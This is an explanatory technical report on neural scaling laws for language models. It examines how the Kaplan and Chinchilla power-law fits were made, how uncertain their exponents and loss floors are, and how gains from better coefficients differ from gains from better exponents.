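# Neural scaling laws and the limits of learning efficiency: what the power-law fits do and do not show

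## What is a neural scaling law, and what do its terms mean?

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a neural network's prediction error to the resources used to train it: the number of adjustable parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Researchers train many networks of different sizes, record the error of each, and look for a simple formula that passes near all the points. For language models, a power law fits over a wide range. The error keeps falling slowly as the resources grow.

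The main practical use of scaling laws is extrapolation. A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so developers often choose that model's design by extrapolating from smaller runs (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, *(Mis)Fitting*, 2025). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance this way, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute (Liu, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*). Researchers observed such power laws before large language models existed. *(Mis)Fitting* traces the observation back to Banko and Brill, who saw a power law in 2001 in the task of choosing between easily confused words. Hestness and colleagues reported similar curves for deep networks in 2017.

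### Loss, and why it cannot reach zero

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training text.

The score is the loss, or cross-entropy. For a text of $T$ tokens, Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, gives it as

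$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(w_i \mid w_{<i}),$$

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token $w_i$, given the tokens before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, that token adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the sum. The unit is the nat (with logarithms to base 2 it would be the bit, and the same token would cost 2 bits). A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would score 10.8 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and one can read it as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is still choosing. A loss of 1.94 nats is a perplexity of about 7.

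Lower cross-entropy is better, but it can't reach zero, even for a predictor that knows all the true probabilities. The next token after "the capital of France is" is nearly certain, but "she opened the" could be followed by door, letter, window or many other words. Liu writes cross-entropy as the sum of the entropy of the true next-token distribution, which no learner can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

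A scaling law includes a constant, $E$, called the floor. It is the loss that remains in the fit as parameters and data go to infinity, and the reducible loss is whatever lies above it. $E$ is an extrapolated number. People often interpret it as the entropy of the text, but nobody has measured that entropy separately to check.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

The resources go by three letters. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $C$ the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The three are not independent. To process one token, a standard transformer (the network design behind nearly all large language models) multiplies by each parameter about once and adds the result to a running total, which makes roughly $2N$ operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That gives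 $6N$ operations per token, and over the whole run

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The shortcut leaves out a small part of the network's computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a full count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the shortcut's estimate.

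### Power laws and straight lines

A quantity $y$ follows a power law in $x$ when $y = kx^{-a}$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log k - a\log x,$$

which is the equation of a straight line if the axes show $\log x$ and $\log y$. That is all there is to the famous straight lines of scaling plots. The exponent $a$ sets the slope of the line. The coefficient $k$ sets its height and leaves the slope alone.

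On such a line, every tenfold increase in $x$ multiplies $y$ by the same factor, $10^{-a}$. Returns diminish, because each further reduction by that factor requires an increase in $x$ ten times as large as the last, but $y$ keeps falling. Exponential decay is much faster, because each fixed *addition* to $x$ multiplies $y$ by the same factor. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted both shapes to their loss curves for growing data, and the best power law had a squared error 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponential.

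If the loss has a floor $E$, so that $L = E + kx^{-a}$, then $L - E$ makes a straight line on a log-log plot, but $L$ flattens as it nears $E$. Fitting a straight line to $L$ without subtracting the floor therefore gives too shallow a slope. Barkeshli and colleagues find that this mistake can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

### The two founding fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate law for each resource, in each case making sure that the other resources were not holding the model back:

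$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\quad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095},\quad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are coefficients. Their values depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them. Their main findings were the exponents and how little the loss depended on anything besides parameter count, data and compute. At a fixed parameter count, varying the network's proportions by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

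These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters, 1,500 times the data, or a million times the compute (since $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$).

None of the three formulas includes a minimum loss, so each predicts that loss falls toward zero as scale increases. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not be right, because language has some entropy and the loss must level off above zero. They saw no sign of levelling off in the range they tested and did not know where the minimum lay. They also noticed that beyond about $10^{24}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws cross at a loss of about 1.7 nats per token, which they conjectured might be the entropy of language.

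Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their question was how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and a longer training run. They answered it in three ways, and one of those was to fit a single formula to all the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

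with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Here $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor. The term with $N$ is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, even after perfect training. The term with $D$ is the penalty for having taken a finite number of training steps on a finite sample of text. $A$ and $B$ are coefficients, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exponents. (A warning about vocabulary: Hoffmann and colleagues sometimes call the exponents "coefficients" too.)

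All three of their methods led to nearly the same recommendation, to grow parameters and tokens in about equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any new compute into parameters, and later work traced the disagreement largely to details of measurement. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used about the same compute, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. The formula and its constants are now called "Chinchilla" too. The constants are less certain than the recommendation, because Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants fit a reconstruction of the original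 data poorly. The calculations below use the constants as published.

### The best loss that a compute budget can buy

Fix the compute $C$. Since $C = 6ND$, choosing $N$ also settles $D = C/(6N)$, and the reducible loss becomes a function of $N$ alone:

$$R(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}.$$

A larger model shrinks the left-hand term. It also leaves fewer tokens within the budget, which raises the other one. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to $N$ is zero, and after multiplying through by $N$ that condition reads

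$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

So at the best split the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio to each other, whatever the budget. With Chinchilla's exponents the data penalty is always about a fifth larger than the parameter penalty. Combining this condition with $6ND = C$ gives the compute-optimal sizes:

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

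Now put these back into the loss. The parameter penalty goes as $N^{-\alpha}$, so in terms of compute its exponent is $\alpha$ times $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The data penalty goes as $D^{-\beta}$, so its exponent is $\beta$ times $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is the same number. The two terms therefore merge into one power law:

$$L_{opt}(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

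For Chinchilla's constants, $\gamma = 0.0952/0.62 \approx 0.154$ and $K$ is about 1,070.

The formula for $\gamma$ is easier to understand as a reciprocal, $1/\gamma = 1/\alpha + 1/\beta$. Halving both the parameter penalty and the data penalty halves the reducible loss. The first takes $2^{1/0.34}$, or 7.7, times the parameters, and the second takes $2^{1/0.28}$, or 11.9, times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it increases by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91. Halving the reducible loss again takes another factor of about 91.

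| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 0.639 | 2.33 | 10.3 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.315 | 2.01 | 7.4 |
| $10^{25}$ | 0.155 | 1.85 | 6.3 |
| $10^{27}$ | 0.077 | 1.77 | 5.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.69 | 5.4 |

The lower rows are extrapolations, since none of the runs behind the fit came anywhere near $10^{27}$ FLOP.

Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 is for the whole loss, while Chinchilla's 0.154 is for only the part above the floor, so the two can't be compared directly. When Chinchilla's curve is plotted as total loss, its slope at $10^{21}$ FLOP is about 0.04, which is not far from Kaplan's figure.

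### Efficient in what?

If one model or method "learns more efficiently" than another, that can mean it reaches a lower loss with the same compute, the same number of tokens, or the same number of parameters. These three comparisons can give different results. The table shows how much they differ by applying Chinchilla's formula to the model sizes and amounts of training data of Gopher, Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B. The LLaMA row is only an illustration, because it lies far outside the range of the fit and Meta used different text and a different vocabulary.

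| Shape | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.259 |

Of these shapes, Chinchilla's reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, but not for a given number of tokens. By the formula, a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would need about 480 billion tokens to match the loss that Gopher's shape reaches with 300 billion, though it would use only 40 percent of Gopher's compute. Gopher's shape is therefore more data-efficient but less compute-efficient. Kaplan and colleagues called large models "sample-efficient" in this sense, because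 a larger network reaches a given loss with fewer examples, though it needs more computation for each one.

The smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, makes by far the most efficient use of its parameters. Its total loss is within a few percent of Chinchilla's with a ninth of the parameters, because it was trained on more than ten times as much text. The extra training can be worthwhile because a small model is cheaper to run afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20 and GPT-3 about 1.7. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, ignoring the cost of using the model.

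Architecture can also change the balance between parameters and compute. Kaplan and colleagues tested transformers that apply the same parameters repeatedly. These performed slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but used more compute per parameter.

In the two original fits of loss against compute, the models read nearly all their text only once, so $D$ counts both the tokens processed and the distinct tokens available. A learner that rereads its text, or studies it in some cleverer way, might get more from each distinct token than $\beta = 0.28$ implies. The fits provide almost no evidence on whether it would.

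### Whose slopes are they?

A scaling-law fit records how one family of methods behaved on one kind of data. Many arguments about the future of AI nevertheless treat the hundredfold increase in resources for each halving of the loss as a law of nature. The rest of this report examines whether the slopes of these fits reflect learning itself, the data or present methods.

If scaling laws are facts about learning, every possible learner faces something like them, and research cannot make the line steeper. If they instead come from the structure of human text, training on different data might give a different slope. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a popular version of this second view, in which the power law in the loss comes from power laws in language itself, such as the steep drop in frequency from common words to rare ones. Their own experiments count against the simplest form of this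 view, because they got power laws in the loss even when the data contained none.

If the exponents depend on current methods, people or AI systems doing AI research might improve them. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote as though the exponents could be improved, urging that future models and training approaches try to raise them. Liu derives exponents close to Chinchilla's from features of the transformer and its output layer, which imply that reducible loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-1/6}$. On Liu's most optimistic estimate, different architectures could make it fall as $C^{-1/2}$. Halving the reducible loss would then take four times the compute, instead of the 91 times implied by Chinchilla's fit.

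## How firmly do the measurements fix the exponents and the floor?

Researchers measure losses, then infer the exponent and the floor from how the loss curve bends as models grow. The inferred values are less certain than the neat lines on the plots make them look.

### Leaving out the floor

If Chinchilla's compute-optimal curve were exactly right, with a floor of 1.69 nats and a compute exponent of 0.154, five runs at $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$, $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP would end at losses of 3.54, 2.99, 2.60, 2.33 and 2.14 nats. Someone who didn't know the floor could guess one, subtract it from each loss, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of what remains.

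| Assumed floor (nats) | Fitted exponent | Largest miss on the five runs | Predicted loss at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Predicted loss at $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.054 | 2.8% | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| 1.50 | 0.126 | 1.0% | 1.85 | 1.70 |
| 1.69 (true) | 0.154 | 0% | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| 1.82 | 0.182 | 1.2% | 1.96 | 1.88 |

Fitting the data without a floor gives an exponent about a third of its true value and very near Kaplan's 0.050. The fitted line still passes within 3 percent of every run, which looks fine on a log-log plot. But two orders of magnitude beyond the runs, it predicts a loss below the floor used to generate the data.

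The rows for 1.50 and 1.82 are more troubling, because both guesses fit to within about 1 percent and their exponents differ by almost half. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss at the large runs, so the line through it has to be steeper. (With five noiseless points, a careful person would notice that the misses form a pattern. Noise of a percent or so would hide it.)

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, did this exercise more faithfully. They generated training curves from Chinchilla's formula at Kaplan's model sizes, counted compute as Kaplan had, and fitted Kaplan's formula without a floor. They got an exponent of 0.066, which they compare with 0.057, Kaplan's figure before a correction for batch size. These are close, so most of the apparent threefold gap between the two studies disappears. The formula without a floor also fits the synthetic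 curves well over Kaplan's range, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues saw no need for one.

Real models show the same effect. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six models from Pythia, an openly released family that all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Dropping the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times larger. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) fitted lines to the logarithm of the whole loss, and used only the stretch of points with the least curvature, to avoid bias in deciding where the power law stopped. Because this procedure selects for straightness, the straightness of the result is weak evidence for a power law.

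The floor also depends on the model. A model with a short context can't use anything further back, so its floor should be higher than that of a model with a long context. For a two-layer transformer that sees only 100 tokens at a time, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a floor of 2.80 nats on a collection of educational web text. Elsewhere in the same work, they use 3.18 nats as a rough stand-in for the entropy of that text. They also point out that natural language has no true generating distribution, and hence no intrinsically defined entropy.

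### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed about model size

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, while Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly $C^{0.50}$. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would be 29 times as large by Kaplan's estimate and 10 times as large by Hoffmann's.

Most of the disagreement comes from which parameters each team counted. A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. These embedding parameters make up nearly all of a tiny model and a negligible share of a huge one. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of both the parameter count and the compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. From the published Chinchilla model shapes, Pearce and Song derived an approximate conversion,

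$$N_{total} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3},$$

where $N$ here excludes embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million non-embedding parameters, well inside Kaplan's range of 768 to 1.5 billion. As models grow through that range the embedding share shrinks, so the non-embedding count rises faster than the total. A power law fitted to the non-embedding count therefore comes out too steep. Putting the conversion into Chinchilla's formula, Pearce and Song got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 over Kaplan's model sizes.

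They then checked this on five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the models' parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy in the same way with two-layer transformers.

In 2024, Porian and colleagues also reran Kaplan's study at larger scale. According to Pearce and Song, Porian's team too attributed most of the discrepancy to the missing embeddings, followed by warmup and then incomplete tuning of other training settings. Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the step size rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues gave it a fixed length, which was too long for small models and made them look less efficient than they were.

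Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different part of the schedule, the decay of the step size over the run. If they were right, switching from Kaplan's decay schedule to Chinchilla's should have lowered the exponent, but in Pearce and Song's small experiments it rose from 0.46 to 0.49. Those models were tiny, so I don't expect them to settle how scheduling affects large ones.

### Refitting Chinchilla

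Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula without a table of the training runs behind it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and his co-workers at the research group Epoch AI checked the fit by recovering the runs from a scatter plot. They converted the plot to vector graphics, then read model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. The colour scale limited the precision of the loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five outliers trained on very little text for their size, and refitted the same formula with the same procedure.

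| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| Parameter exponent $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| Data exponent $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Parameter coefficient $A$ | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| Data coefficient $B$ | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |

The standard errors come from refitting the formula to thousands of random resamples of the runs, a method called bootstrapping. The parameter exponent barely changed, but the data exponent and the floor each changed by about four standard errors.

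The cause was that the original code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding added to the error, since printing the exponent 0.2849 as 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

Early stopping also explains the original paper's surprisingly narrow error bars. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the recovery with a more exact method and found an interval more than forty times as wide, centred near 0.50.

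The refit raises the compute exponent from 0.154 to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of the 91 times implied by the published constants. Yet at $10^{27}$ FLOP the refitted curve predicts a loss of 1.86 nats, higher than the published curve's 1.77, because its floor is higher. Comparing exponents alone can therefore give the wrong idea of which curve predicts the lower loss at a given amount of compute.

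Barkeshli and colleagues also questioned the formula itself. Using the same recovered runs, they fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size. The data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, and the squared error fell to about a sixth of the single formula's. Some improvement was inevitable because separate curves have many more adjustable constants. But extra constants alone don't explain why flexible regression methods also predicted held-out runs with about half the error of Chinchilla's formula.

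They also found that the exponents shifted with the range of runs included in the fit, and ordinary error bars don't include this variation. Each loss in the fit depends on how well someone tuned that run. Small models often have a higher loss than they could reach, because better parameters exist but training fails to find them. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that with perfect tuning at every size, the power law in parameter count might disappear.

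### Many curves through the same points

A fitting program returns one set of constants, but many others may fit the data nearly as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a search that provably bounds the predictions of every near-optimal fit. On a synthetic example, they found two curves whose fitting error was within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the training range, the curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

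They also took four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and Meta's Llama 3, and looked for curves that fit the runs at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss varied among these curves by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread reflects poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's misfit was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum.

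These factors are less serious than they sound if the goal is only to predict the loss, because the curves are very flat at large scale. On the refitted Chinchilla curve at $10^{25}$ FLOP, a 1 percent error in the loss corresponds to roughly a factor of three in compute. A forecast can therefore be very accurate in nats but still give a poor estimate of how much compute a method saves.

The $N$ and $D$ penalties are also hard to separate when every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, because $N$ and $D$ then rise together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested such fits on runs with other ratios and found an average $R^2$ of 0.78 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

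Some fitting errors do not affect the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size by fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method gives biased answers even on noise-free data. Open Athena, the foundation behind the work, published simulations online in which unequal values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ produced wrong intercepts but accurate exponents.

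### Could the line bend later?

A straight line over several orders of magnitude is good evidence about those orders of magnitude. To see how little it reveals about the next few, take the functional form from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which joins several power laws smoothly:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}.$$

Here $a$ is the floor, $d_i$ the location of a break, $c_i$ the change in exponent there, and $f_i$ the smoothness of the change. Suppose the exponent drops from 0.15 to 0.10 at a gentle break ($f = 1$) located at a hundred times the scale of the largest run. At the largest run, the break raises the reducible loss by 0.05 percent, which no fit could detect. At ten thousand times that scale, the reducible loss is 26 percent above the straight-line forecast.

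With enough breaks, a broken power law can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence is that it extrapolated accurately in tests and usually needed few breaks. Bends do occur in practice. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) found that, of four forms, a broken power law best described how error fell with more data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes curves that start flat before the power law sets in, and others that fall, rise and fall again.

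For language models, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted a floor plus two power-law terms in compute. The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the slope gets shallower with scale, and a slope measured at small scale overestimates later improvement.

The curve could also bend the other way and steepen. In a stretched exponential, the reducible loss is $A\exp(-(x/x_0)^s)$, and its slope on a log-log plot is $s(x/x_0)^s$. For $s = 0.02$, that slope steepens by only 20 percent over four orders of magnitude, so the curve looks very much like a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues found that power laws fit clearly better than plain exponentials, where $s = 1$, but that comparison doesn't rule out small values of $s$. A stretched exponential would also need a higher floor than a power law to match the same points, which is another reason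 to distrust the floor.

Changing how the penalties combine can matter too. *Skaling* (2026) added a coupling between the parameter and data terms. On one full grid of runs, this raised $R^2$ only from 0.995 to 0.998, but it cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds.

### The record of extrapolation

Still, scaling laws have a good forecasting record. The best-known example is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, which used a fit with a floor and small runs trained by the same method as GPT-4. In 2026 Held and colleagues reported that their Delphi scaling laws extrapolated 300 times past the fit.

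Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined Delphi's runs, one of their four sets, and again found rival curves that fit equally well but diverge widely when extrapolated that far. The successful forecast is therefore evidence for the curve that Held and colleagues chose, but the small runs alone did not single it out. Published successes are also a selected sample, because laboratories have less reason to publish forecasts that failed.

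*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* used a broader sample, estimating more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models. The estimates were substantially more accurate when they included losses from partway through training as well as final losses. Models close in size to the target generally gave the best predictions.

### What one can safely read off a fit

Enough researchers have now reanalyzed the recovered Chinchilla runs to show which conclusions hold when the method changes. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fixed both exponents at one third on theoretical grounds, left out some runs with too little training, and still matched the data well.

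| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | Exponent of best model size | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula as published | 0.45 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, neural-network regression | 0.48 | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Liu and Gore, fixed exponents | 0.50 | 0.167 | 64 times |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted formula | 0.51 | 0.178 | 49 times |

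Every analysis of the data supports the advice to grow parameters and data at about the same rate. The compute exponent is somewhere around 0.15 to 0.18 for these models on this text, so returns diminish steeply. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish a data exponent of one third from one of 0.37, or to support a theory because it predicts one of those values. The floor is known even less precisely than the exponents.

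None of these numbers automatically carries over to another method or another kind of data. Barkeshli and colleagues got a compute exponent of 0.21 from their two-layer transformers on web text. Lavie, Levi and Kahn note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that even preprocessing the data differently can change an exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. Such a model can forecast the loss of a larger run with the same recipe and data, but the forecast gets less reliable the further that run is from the runs used in the fit.

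## How does a better coefficient differ from a better exponent?

Refits of Chinchilla's runs disagree about whether the compute exponent is nearer 0.15 or 0.18. If a new training method actually raised the exponent from 0.15 to 0.18, it could be worth more than ten times the compute for a very large training run. Most known improvements lower the coefficient instead, and are worth about the same multiple of compute at every scale.

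### A gain that stays the same

Write the reducible loss as $R = aC^{-\gamma}$, where $a$ is the coefficient. If a new method divides $a$ by $k$, then

$$\frac{a}{k}\,C^{-\gamma} = a\left(k^{1/\gamma}\,C\right)^{-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the loss that the old method would reach with $k^{1/\gamma}$ times the compute. That factor doesn't depend on $C$, so it is the same for runs of any size. At $\gamma = 0.15$, dividing the reducible loss by 1.1 is equivalent to using $1.1^{6.67}$, or about 1.9, times the compute. Dividing it by 1.5 is equivalent to using 15 times the compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) uses the same inversion to show how quickly the required compute rises as a target loss nears the floor.

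Because $1/\gamma$ is large, a method can save a lot of compute while lowering the loss only slightly. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which Muon, a newer rule for updating a network's parameters, is about 40 percent more compute-efficient than the standard AdamW across scales. On a curve with an exponent of 0.15, that gain lowers the reducible loss by only 5 percent.

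The factor $k^{1/\gamma}$ is a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as the function $f(C)$ for which a model trained by the old method with compute $C$ performs as well as one trained by the new method with $C/f(C)$. If only the coefficient has changed, $f$ is constant, and one careful comparison at any scale is enough to measure it. Multiplying physical compute by the gain gives effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to perform as well.

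A method that improves only the use of data lowers the overall coefficient by less than it lowers the data coefficient. In Liu and Gore's formula, where both exponents are one third, the overall coefficient is proportional to the square root of the product of the parameter and data coefficients. Dividing the data coefficient by 1.1 has the same effect as training on 1.33 times as many tokens, and the compute-equivalent gain is also 1.33. The best number of tokens per parameter falls by the same factor, so the best model is somewhat larger relative to its data.

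If coefficient gains were independent, they would multiply. Ten changes that each divided the reducible loss by 1.1 would together reduce it as much as about 575 times the compute. In practice the gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues measured four changes to the transformer one at a time, the product of the gains was 3.55, but all four changes together gave a gain of 1.33.

### A gain that grows

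Now let the new method have a higher exponent, $\gamma'$, and let $C_0$ be the compute at which the two loss curves cross. With $R_0$ for the reducible loss at that point, the curves are

$$R_{old} = R_0\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\gamma},\qquad R_{new} = R_0\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\gamma'}.$$

To match what the new method reaches with compute $C$, the old one needs $g$ times as much, where

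$$g(C) = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma'/\gamma - 1}.$$

When the exponent changes from 0.15 to 0.18, the power is 0.2. The table compares this change, with the crossover at $10^{20}$ FLOP, to one that divides the reducible loss by 1.1. The first column is the new method's compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from lower coefficient | Change in reducible loss | Gain from higher exponent | Change in reducible loss |
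|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 1.9 times | −9% | 0.4 times | +15% |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.9 times | −9% | 1 time | 0% |
| $10^{22}$ | 1.9 times | −9% | 2.5 times | −13% |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.9 times | −9% | 6.3 times | −24% |
| $10^{26}$ | 1.9 times | −9% | 16 times | −34% |
| $10^{28}$ | 1.9 times | −9% | 40 times | −42% |

The higher exponent hurts performance below $10^{20}$ FLOP, and it doesn't overtake the lower coefficient until about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. A larger change in exponent would have a much greater effect. If the exponent doubles, the compute the old method needs to keep up grows as the square of the new method's compute, as *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) points out.

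For the same pair of curves, the gain depends on whether it is calculated from the old method's compute budget or the new method's. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's budget, which changes the power in the formula to $1 - \gamma/\gamma'$. An old-method run of $10^{26}$ FLOP then corresponds to a gain of 10 instead of 16.

The crossover matters as much as the exponents. Moving it from $10^{20}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP cuts the gain at $10^{26}$ FLOP from 16 to 4. Raising the exponent while keeping the coefficient $a$ fixed also sets the crossover, at one FLOP, because $a$ is the reducible loss that the fit gives for a run of that size. The gain at $10^{26}$ FLOP is then about 160,000.

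Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, then varied the gap between the old and new exponents by 25 percent either way. When they kept the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Keeping the coefficients fixed instead widened the range to between 17 and 2.16 million. When exponents differ, a method with a higher coefficient can still perform better with more compute. In their fits, transformers have about twice the coefficient of the older LSTM networks but overtake them at roughly $10^{13}$ FLOP.

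A higher exponent also increases the share of reducible loss that each later doubling of compute removes, from 9.9 percent at an exponent of 0.15 to 11.7 percent at 0.18. A later improvement that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has the same effect as a doubling, so it also removes more of the loss when the exponent is higher.

This benefit can be expressed in two ways. In units of the new method's compute, doubling effective compute removes 11.7 percent. In units of the old method's compute, doubling effective compute still removes 9.9 percent, but doubling physical compute now multiplies effective compute by $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3. A forecast should use either the higher percentage or the higher multiplier, because using both counts the benefit twice.

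### What small experiments can miss

A researcher who tested the method from the table at $10^{18}$ FLOP would probably drop it, because at that scale it needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old method. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and infer that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering such methods as well as from using them.

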